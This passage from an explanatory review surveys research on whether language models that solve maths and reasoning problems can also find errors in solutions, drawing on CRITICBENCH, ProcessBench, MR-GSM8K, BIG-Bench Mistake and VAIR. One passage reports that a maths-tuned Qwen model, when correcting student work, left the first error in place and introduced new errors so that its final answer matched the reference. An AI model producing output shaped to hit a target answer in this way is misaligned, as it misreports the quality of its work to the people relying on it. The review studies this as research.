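Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models asked to judge a solution also tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the two solutions. On hard problems, when a model wrongly rejected a correct solution, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. A better solver would have made fewer of those mistakes.

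### Comparing models with one another

In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) collected 3,825 model-written solutions to problems in five domains: mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, programming and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects in a list. Fifteen models attempted the problems, gave verdicts on whether the solutions were correct, and tried to correct them. Two other models, which their developers had trained to write critiques, gave only verdicts. The table shows some of the results. The verdict score is ordinary F1 for spotting flawed solutions, and random guessing scores 50.8. Before correction, 48.4% of the solutions were correct.

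| Model | Problems solved | Verdict score | Correct after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 86.0 | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7% | 59.9 | 51.2% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 58.4% | 64.0 | 49.8% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 55.5% | 52.5 | 46.9% |
| Phi-2 | 45.2% | 25.8 | 45.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.3% | 51.8 | 42.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 31.7% | 41.3 | 42.3% |

Lin and colleagues describe a linear relation between how accurately models solve problems and how accurately they judge solutions, with both rising at nearly the same rate. Their published averages give a correlation of about 0.80 across the fifteen models, or 0.67 without GPT-4, so the two are related, but loosely. Correction accuracy also rose by about half a point for each point of solving accuracy, but eleven of the fifteen models made the solutions less accurate overall when they tried to correct them.

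Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, is the clearest exception. It solved more problems than Vicuna-33B but scored half as well on verdicts. Lin and colleagues suspect the cause is its training data, which included synthetic textbooks and exercises that taught reasoning but not criticism. The two critique-trained models, Auto-J and UltraCM, have only 13 billion parameters each but scored 65.3 and 61.1. Both beat GPT-3.5's score in the table, although GPT-3.5 reached 69.9 with a different prompt.

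The relation also varied by domain. GPT-4 solved 69.0% of the mathematics problems and scored 92.6 for its verdicts on solutions to them, but it solved 94.7% of the algorithmic tasks and scored only 63.5 for its verdicts. The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Random guessing would score 57 in mathematics, where most of the solutions were flawed, and 41 on the algorithmic tasks, where most were sound.

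Lin and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent on single problems. Sometimes a model solved a problem and corrected the supplied solution, but gave the wrong verdict on whether that solution was correct. On many other problems, the model got only the verdict right. This second pattern is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a yes-or-no verdict is often right by luck. Both patterns were less common in larger models.

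Larger studies support the general trend. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that better solvers gave more accurate verdicts across 21 models and nine datasets, though they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,444 problems and found a strong, nearly linear relation between solving ability and balanced accuracy. The correlation was above 0.9 for problems of medium difficulty but much weaker for hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even for the best solvers.

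The relationship is less clear for proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models attempt 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and judge 91 model-written proofs of the same statements. Better solvers caught more of the flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the sound ones (−0.49), so solving ability was only weakly related to balanced F1 (0.21).

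GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the best solver, with 62.1% of its proofs correct. It caught 63.7% of the flawed proofs and accepted 53.3% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58.5%. The open model gpt-oss-120b proved only 5.7% of the statements but had a balanced accuracy of 64.2%. On a larger set of proofs, nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from treating conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as errors. The stronger solvers may therefore have been stricter without being much better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

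### The same model on solved and unsolved problems

Newer and larger models are better at most things, so a correlation across models doesn't show that solving a problem helps a model check it. Zhang and colleagues looked for that link within each of two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They used 800 ProcessBench items, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, each with a problem and someone else's solution. Each model attempted every problem and, in a separate task, named the first wrong step in the solution or reported that there was none. Each model did both tasks three times.

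Accuracy at checking was 34 to 46 points higher on problems the same model had solved:

| Model and problems | Checked correctly, if solved | Checked correctly, if not solved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% | 42.0 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% | 38.4 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% | 34.1 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% | 45.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two tasks draw on some of the same abilities. The differences are large, but some rest on very few problems. GPT-5 failed so few GSM8K problems that its 16.1% is five correct judgements out of 31, from about ten problems. The significance tests also treat the three runs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

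A more serious objection, which Zhang and colleagues raise themselves, is that a hard problem may be difficult both to solve and to check, even if the two tasks use different skills. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. A model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and it correctly checks 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Within each group, solving a problem makes no difference to the model's chance of checking it correctly.

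Three-quarters of the problems this model solves are easy, so it checks 65% of them correctly (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%). Only an eighth of the problems it fails to solve are easy, so it checks 27.5% of those correctly. The 37.5-point difference is about what Zhang and colleagues found, even though solving a problem did not help the model check it. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole tasks, with more accurate verdicts on the datasets that were easier for models to solve.

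Difficulty could also have affected which problems came with sound solutions, because other models wrote the solutions and would have made fewer errors on easy problems. On MATH, GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the sound solutions and 7.4% of the flawed ones. Those rates could be the same for problems GPT-5 solved and problems it didn't, and its whole 46-point difference would still appear if 79% of the solved problems came with sound solutions, compared with 22% of the unsolved ones. Similar calculations could account for the differences in the other three rows. A comparison using only flawed solutions would remove this effect, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

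### What a step-numbering fault would do

If the models counted steps from 1 while the answer key counted from 0, they would lose the mark for every error they located correctly but keep their marks for sound solutions. The results on GSM8K look like that:

| Checker | Tested by | Sound accepted | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zheng and colleagues | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| o1-mini, an early reasoning model | Zheng and colleagues | 97.9% | 88.9% |
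| GPT-4 | Zhang and colleagues | 91.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | Zhang and colleagues | 97.1% | 4.8% |

Other tests also make the 5% hard to believe. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that four models, simply asked to check the whole solution, scored between 46% and 81% on flawed GSM8K solutions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test that avoided the numbering problem by telling models to count from 1 and converting their replies. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, located 52% of the first errors, compared with about 19% for guessing from a step's position alone.

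The tan 315° example shows that the numbering problem affected at least one item. A score below guessing doesn't prove that the numbering was wrong, since a model that approved most flawed solutions would also score that low. An off-by-one error can't explain GPT-4's answer to a word problem about counting good days in a month, where it blamed step 5 and the annotators had chosen step 2. Zhang and colleagues have published their results, so anyone can count how often a model's number was exactly one above the label.

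Correcting such a fault could remove most of the reported 88-point gap. If GPT-5 had located 70.0% of the errors, as GPT-4o did, its balanced F1 on GSM8K would be 81.4% and the gap would be 16 points. If it had located 88.9%, as o1-mini did, the gap would be under 5 points.

The fault would also undermine the comparison between solved and unsolved problems. If nearly every flawed solution counts as a failure, a model's checking score mostly reflects how many of the supplied solutions were sound rather than how well the model finds errors.

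GPT-5's implausibly low solving score on MATH needs a different explanation. The model did very well on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, so the marking may have rejected correct MATH answers written in another form. If so, many of the "unsolved" problems were really solved, and the reported MATH gap of 16.9 points is too low.

### Telling the views apart

A better test would compare models that solve equally well but were trained differently. If a single ability determines both skills, those models should also check equally well. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this test. In the two smaller models, the copies trained to solve and the copies trained to judge had similar solving scores (20.2% and 21.7% for the smallest, 28.5% and 29.5% for the next), but the copies trained to judge gave clearly more accurate verdicts. Solving ability therefore can't fully explain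 checking ability in those models, at least for verdicts on final answers.

Kong and colleagues' results include a similar pair of much stronger models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each proved 37.1% of the statements, but GPT-5.2 caught 57% of the flawed proofs, while Gemini caught 41%. Gemini accepted 99% of the sound proofs, and GPT-5.2 accepted only 61%. The models differ in many ways besides their training, and much of the contrast may come from how readily each rejects a proof.

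Lu and colleagues' results favour the single-ability view. They compared Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which raised solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average. The training also made the models much more useful for judging solutions from other model families. But it made them accept more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their own family. The training may also have taught them more than how to solve problems.

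Another approach is to adjust for the difficulty of each item. A simple statistical model would be:

log-odds that model m checks item i correctly = aₘ + dᵢ + β × sₘᵢ

Here aₘ is how good the model is at checking overall, dᵢ is how easy the item is to check, and sₘᵢ is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. β comes from comparing models that solved a problem with models that failed it, when all of them checked the same solution, so neither the difficulty of the problem nor the soundness of the solution could explain a difference in how well they checked. In the invented example above, β would be zero despite the 37.5-point difference. A clearly positive β would be much better evidence than a raw difference like that one that being able to solve a problem helps a model check it.

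Testing this view requires many more models than the two that Zhang and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues' experiment would suit such a test, since all 15 of their models attempted each problem 64 times and judged one another's solutions. The analysis should treat sound and flawed solutions separately, because Zhou and colleagues found that checkers accepted more sound solutions when the problems were easier, but did not catch flawed ones at a consistently higher rate. Being able to solve a problem may therefore prevent false alarms more than missed errors. On Kong and colleagues' proofs, however, the better solvers missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms.

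## Finding the first wrong step in a worked solution

In an early test, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*) found that the best model they tried located mistakes only about half the time, in puzzles where people with no special training almost always agreed on where the mistake was. If checking is easier than solving, a model that can solve a problem should do better than this at finding the line where someone else's working goes wrong.

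### Finding a mistake and repairing it

The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset has 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of puzzle. In one puzzle, the task is to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. The solution correctly places "phone" before "ponderosa", but the next step gives the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". This step is the first wrong one, even though the last line restores the missing word and gives the right answer.

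The models had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best of the five tested. It was right 39.8% of the time when it gave one answer for the whole solution and 52.9% when it judged each step separately. Writing out its reasoning about each step raised its score on one kind of puzzle, tracking objects that people swap, to 90.7%. On logical deduction, the same method lowered its score from 67.7% to 10.3%, apparently because it reported no error in most of the flawed solutions.

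Judging every step separately tends to produce more false alarms, since each judgement is another chance to reject a sound step. A checker that wrongly rejects one sound step in ten would accept a sound eight-step solution only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Tyen and colleagues then tested repair on its own. A program deleted the first wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and finish the solution from there. For comparison, the program did the same at a random step.

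| Puzzle | Errors located by GPT-4, judging each step | Wrong answers PaLM 2 repaired, given the location | Repaired, given a random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 65.3% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 42.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing nested brackets | 44.3% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

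(The first column also counts solutions that GPT-4 correctly reported as having no mistake.)

Knowing the mistake's location led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many repairs. PaLM 2 could often write a better step once a program had pointed to the bad one, although it located at most 25% of the mistakes itself. This supports the view that solving and checking are separate skills, but the evidence from repairs is limited. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location, and PaLM 2 only had to write something different, without having to recognise what the mistake was.

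Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate errors, each time leaving out the kind of puzzle they would test it on. It located errors better than a larger version without this training on four of the five kinds of puzzle. A model can apparently be better than another at locating errors without being better at solving problems.

### Verdict, location and reason

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits marking into three parts. A model first judges whether a solution is sound. If it correctly rejects a flawed one, it must name the first wrong step. If it names the right step, a marker checks whether its explanation of the error is also correct.

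The 2,999 solutions came from MetaMath-7B, a small maths model, and about half were flawed. Some answered ordinary GSM8K problems, others answered them in code, and the rest worked backwards to find a number missing from the problem. One such problem asks for X when a shopper buys five phones at $700 each, pays $X and gets $500 in change.

The overall score is a weighted sum, and the published results fit these weights:

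MR-Score = 0.2 × verdict + 0.3 × location + 0.5 × reason

The verdict term is a correlation between the model's verdicts and the correct ones, so a checker that approves every solution scores 0. The other two terms are shares of the flawed solutions. The table gives results for prompts without examples.

| Model | Sound accepted | Flawed caught | First error located | Reason also right | MR-Score |
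|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.3% | 96.8% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 70.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.3% | 95.6% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 38.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 23.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7% | 57.1% | 19.1% | 13.5% | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 77.3% | 52.3% | 9.8% | 5.1% | 11.6 |
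| MetaMath-70B | 7.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Models that did about equally well at solving GSM8K problems differed more than tenfold on this score. Part of that spread came from models not doing the marking task, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests that solving problems and finding errors are separate skills. MetaMath-70B scored zero because it couldn't follow the marking instructions, and specialised maths models like it tended to answer the problem instead. This is a real limitation of such training, but it doesn't show how well a model would recognise an error if it did the marking task.

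GPT-4-Turbo rejected 92% of the flawed solutions but located the error in only 49%. When it found the right step, it also gave the right reason about 95% of the time. On these simple problems, it had more trouble finding the error than explaining it.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 models, scored well above GPT-4-Turbo. Zeng and colleagues report a lead of more than 20 points, but this holds only for o1-preview with no examples in the prompt. o1-mini led by 18.7 points, and o1-preview's lead fell to 17.3 points with three marked examples in the prompt. The o1 models led mainly because they rejected far fewer correct solutions and located far more errors. Rejecting more flawed solutions contributed little, since GPT-4-Turbo already rejected most of them.

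The examples could also distort a model's judgement. Two of the three showed sound solutions, and most models became more lenient after seeing them. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99% of sound solutions, up from 70%, but caught only 8% of flawed ones, down from 52%. The examples should not have had such a large effect on a model that was following the working closely.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the same kind of marking beyond school mathematics to subjects such as physics, chemistry, logic and coding. The o1 models did well there too, but *MR-Ben* reports that many other leading models were far behind.

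### Harder problems

Results on grade-school problems don't show whether the o1 models' lead would hold on difficult mathematics. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors arose naturally. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but some of the right answers were reached through incorrect steps.

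Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more and kept the solution only if three experts agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded. Among the flawed solutions that were kept, the first three experts all agreed on 67% of those from GSM8K and 48% of those from Omni-MATH. The scores therefore cover relatively clear cases, and a checker would probably do worse on the discarded solutions.

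A critic model's answer is easy to read, but researchers have to use a process reward model's scores to work out which step is the first wrong one. They often choose the first step that scores below a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5, while for some models Zheng and colleagues used whichever cut-off worked best on GSM8K.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead calculate a probability for each possible location. If rₜ is the model's estimate of the chance that step t is correct, then:

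P(first error is at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 puts the error at step 3. But the formula gives step 2 a probability of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, and step 3 a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 32%, so step 2 is the most likely location. Two researchers using different methods could get different locations from the same scores.

The next table gives balanced F1 on each collection, from easiest to hardest.

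| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Process reward models** | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on estimated labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| **Critic models** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
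| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

GPT-4o's score falls by 26 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, while o1-mini's falls by only 11. This fits the view that models get better at finding errors as they get better at solving problems, because a model that solves hard problems better should also follow solutions to them better.

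Training a model to solve more problems does not guarantee that it will find more errors, and training it too narrowly may even make it worse at finding them. Alibaba tuned one of the two 72-billion-parameter Qwen models specifically for mathematics, yet that model averaged 45.5 across the four collections, compared with 61.2 for the general version.

Human labels also seem to matter for process reward models. The model trained on them did much better than Math-Shepherd, which was trained on estimated labels. In a 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found the same advantage for large-scale step labels, and the model with the best overall score was trained with them.

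A single score can hide large differences between kinds of error. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter correct solutions and tested nine categories of flaw, including circular arguments, steps that contradict each other, missing conditions and rules borrowed from a setting where they don't apply. The best model scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for people. Process reward models averaged 64.2 on false statements made with great confidence but only 54.4 on missing conditions, where the solution may contain no false line. They did worst on redundant steps (50.5), which aren't necessarily wrong.

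### Giving the checker a correct solution

A model might fail to find an error because it can't solve the problem, or because it can't relate a correct solution to what the student wrote. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) separated these possibilities by giving models the correct solution.

They used 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems, from a collection they call VtG, and 2,077 to harder problems from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of model-written solutions with human labels for each step. Every solution contained an error, and the models had to give the number of the first wrong step. They did this under three conditions:

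- with only the problem and the flawed solution
- with a reference solution as well
- with a corrected version of the flawed solution in place of the reference.

Each model wrote the corrected version itself, using the reference solution and changing only what was wrong. The bracket problem, 3(x + 2) = 15, shows why this might help:

| Reference solution | Student's solution | Corrected student solution |
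|---|---|---|
| x + 2 = 5 | 3x + 2 = 15 | 3x + 6 = 15 |
| x = 3 | 3x = 13 | 3x = 9 |
| | x = 13/3 | x = 3 |

The reference solution divides both sides by 3, while the student tries to expand the bracket. None of the student's lines matches a line in the reference solution, so comparing the two shows only that the final answer is wrong. The student's first line already differs from the first line of the corrected version.

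One of the researchers' examples, about kitchens on a space station, has the same difficulty. The student's solution has six steps and introduces an unknown, x, while the reference solution has three steps and no unknown. The student correctly works out the number of kitchens in each section but forgets to find the total for the whole station.

The results, as percentages of first errors located, were:

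| Model | VtG, no help | With reference | With corrected version | PRM800K, no help | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro, built for tutoring | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
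| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random guess | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |

Averaged across all models except the Qwen model, the reference solution added 9 points on VtG and 8 on PRM800K, and the corrected version added another 4 and 6. Weaker models gained the most from the corrected version. On VtG, Llama3-70B improved by 12 points over its score with the reference solution, while GPT-4o improved by 1 and LearnLM got slightly worse.

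The reference solution helped, but much less than it should have if solving were the main obstacle. Even when given a correct solution, GPT-4o misidentified the first wrong step in 36% of the VtG solutions and 56% of the PRM800K ones. This weakens the argument that a good solver can always check a solution by solving the problem and comparing. Comparing is hard when the two solutions take different routes, because the checker has to work out which of the student's steps are wrong and which are merely different.

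The Qwen model solved 87% of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model in the experiment. But when it had to correct a student's solution, it often left the first error in place and introduced new errors later so that the final answer matched the reference. In one example, it left an error in a step that it could carry out correctly when solving the problem by itself. A manual check found that only 70% of its corrections were sound, compared with at least 93% for the other models. On VtG, it was barely better than a random guess at locating errors when it used its corrections.

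These results also bear on whether solving a particular problem helps a model check other solutions to it. Srivatsa and colleagues, who unlike Zhang and colleagues used only flawed solutions, found at most a weak link. Without help on VtG, GPT-4o located errors about 6 points more often in problems it had solved than in problems it hadn't. The largest difference was about 18 points, for the Qwen model. These figures are not adjusted for problem difficulty.

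The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which errors a checker would locate. The most important feature was how closely the correct solution matched the student's work, which accounted for 17.9% of the total measured importance. Whether the checker had solved the problem accounted for 1.1%, but I give that figure little weight because this measure tends to give higher scores to features that take many values than to yes-or-no ones.

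The models' mistakes in locating errors suggest that they followed the student's reasoning without questioning it. When a student had misread the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred. A misreading can look harmless until it produces an odd result, and a checker that detects only the odd result will pick the wrong step. Many of the misses were close, though. Without help, GPT-4o picked the right step or one next to it on about 80% of the VtG solutions, compared with 44% for a random guess.

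The corrected version may have helped partly because writing it let the models work through the solution, and not only because it follows the student's route. In the other two conditions, the models could not work through the solution in writing because they had to reply with just a step number. Srivatsa and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which could have done this working in all three conditions.

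### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models have since surpassed the early results on BIG-Bench Mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested several models, including OpenAI's o3 and two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B, only one of which was trained for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of error locations each model got right. GPT-4 gave a single answer for the whole solution.

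| Puzzle | GPT-4 | Qwen3, ordinary | Qwen3, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |

The claim that language models can't find reasoning errors is out of date for puzzles like these. But reasoning training helped more on some tasks than others. The two Qwen3 versions scored almost the same on arithmetic and object tracking, and two reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting.

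Some of the improvement probably comes from letting the model write out its reasoning. GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% on tracking objects when it reasoned about each step, close to o3's 92.0%. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-14B scored between 27 and 50 on the four collections when Gadetsky and colleagues read its judgements directly from its probabilities. It scored 11 to 20 points higher on each when Zheng and colleagues let it write critiques and took a majority vote over eight of them.

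Reasoning models can also recover from errors in their own working. Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps and false facts into solutions to problems the models could already solve, then let the models continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "let me check". But a model can recover by working out the result again, without identifying which step was wrong.

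These gains count against a strong version of the separate-skills view, in which better solvers get no better at finding errors. They fit the third view better, although the maths-tuned Qwen models show that a model can still be good at one and poor at the other. The gains also make the first view more plausible for short problems with clear steps, where o1-mini already scored above 90. On longer tasks, *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judgements of the steps that AI agents take when using tools, found that even the strongest models it examined still tended to mark too many steps as correct.

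## How a correct final answer hides bad reasoning

Only 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench reached the correct final answer, so checking the answer would catch most of them. But Zheng and colleagues found that a correct answer is a less reliable sign of correct reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

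Bad reasoning can reach a right answer in several ways. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the question contains negatives. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe similar luck in a small model's solutions. In one type of error, an invalid step happens to give the right answer, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, the "miracle step", the model writes confused working and then suddenly produces the correct result. The researchers suspect that it has often memorized the answer. When they made the model answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers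 included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

Sun and colleagues built a dataset called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning) to test whether checkers detect bad reasoning when the final answer is correct. It has 1,001 items based on problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, each with a correct answer and one of four flaws in the reasoning.

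In one of the problems, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles altogether, and the task is to find how many trucks he has. In a sound solution, t is the number of trucks and t + 2t = 60, so 3t = 60 and t = 20. The last column shows how each flaw could affect this solution.

| Flaw | Items | How the researchers made it | In the toy-car problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | Removed a fact from the question but left the solution alone | The question no longer says there are twice as many cars as trucks |
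| Shuffled steps | 259 | Put the steps in random order | t = 20; t + 2t = 60; let t be the number of trucks; 3t = 60 |
| Missing step | 228 | Deleted an essential step | Let t be the number of trucks, so t = 20 |
| Circular argument | 256 | Had Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer instead of deriving it | There must be 20 trucks because 20 is the only number that fits |

Two control sets have 861 items each, one with sound reasoning and correct answers and the other with both wrong. After reading a marking guide and six marked examples, models graded every solution from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. They also solved the original problems.

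The researchers counted any grade below 3 as catching the flaw, so a model could get credit even if it deducted a mark for the wrong reason.

### What the models accepted

All nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. On VAIR, however, o1 caught only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, caught 83.4%.

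These results contradict the prediction that a model will reliably find errors in solutions to problems it can solve. Models that solved problems almost equally well also differed greatly in how well they checked solutions. Newer models generally did better, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve this skill.

GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution to the toy-car problem. The student cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declared that the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20", but wrote no equation and did no arithmetic. In its assessment, Astra wrote out t + 2t = 60, solved it, and credited the student with equivalent reasoning. It treated the invented principles as a matter of style and supplied the missing mathematics itself, as checkers sometimes do with proofs.

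The example is somewhat ambiguous because the solution also describes 20 as the value that, when doubled to give the number of cars, "completes the set of 60". That condition is correct, and 20 meets it, since 20 + 40 = 60. A teacher who wanted to see how the student found 20 would still deduct marks, but one who accepted guessing and checking might be more generous. Models also caught circular arguments more easily than any other flaw, and had much more trouble with shuffled and missing steps.

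### When a missing step is a mistake

Another VAIR problem concerns Henry's 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the student has to find how far he rode between stops. The solution shows that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gives the answer as 25 without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

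In a shuffled solution to a problem about watching a 52-hour show, the student uses several totals before working them out. GPT-5.4 wrote that the order was "not ideal" but that there was "no real logical flaw". Every equation is true, so whether the solution deserves full marks depends on what the marker expects.

Accepting shuffled steps goes against the instructions, because a shuffled solution scores only 1 in one of the six marked examples. In another, a student invents a missing premise and scores 0. But no example shows a missing step, and the closest guidance is a mention of "logical leaps" in the marking guide, so accepting a missing step may reflect a reasonable view of what a student can leave out.

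People also struggled with missing steps. When Sun and colleagues gave 195 US adults the same marking guide and examples, the participants' accuracy on missing steps was close to chance. In a separate experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect in flawed reasoning.

Even mathematicians can disagree about what makes a proof valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found that 109 mathematicians were divided over whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. Those who accepted it usually kept their view after reading other mathematicians' objection to it. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) found that 94 mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about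 unusual ones, such as a visual argument. A checker can also be too strict about gaps. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected proofs for conventional omissions.

### How people compared with the models

The people in the VAIR experiment had at least a secondary education and worked only on grade-school problems. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems.

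| Task | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% |
| Accepting sound solutions | 83.1% |
| Catching bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Catching bad reasoning with a right answer (VAIR) | 74.5% |

Claude Fable 5 caught more of the flaws than people did, but its solving-checking gap was larger (at least 11 points, compared with 6.3 for people) because it was also much better at solving. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better checking.

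People were also stricter in general, deducting marks from 17% of sound solutions, while no model did so for more than 9.5%. Balanced accuracy across the sound and VAIR solutions is 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, and at least 87% for Fable 5. Even this comparison favours people somewhat, because more than half of the models' VAIR items came from the harder MATH problems.

People spent less time grading than solving, which fits the view that checking is easier. But the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems, so their mistakes weren't simply due to a lack of effort.

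### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the models' difficulty to what they call answer confirmation bias. A model works out the answer, finds the same answer in the solution, and then accepts the steps that lead to it too readily. The evidence for this bias comes from the models' written reasoning and from two kinds of experiment on their internal workings. Sun and colleagues suspect that outcome training encourages the bias, but they did not test this.

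#### Written reasoning

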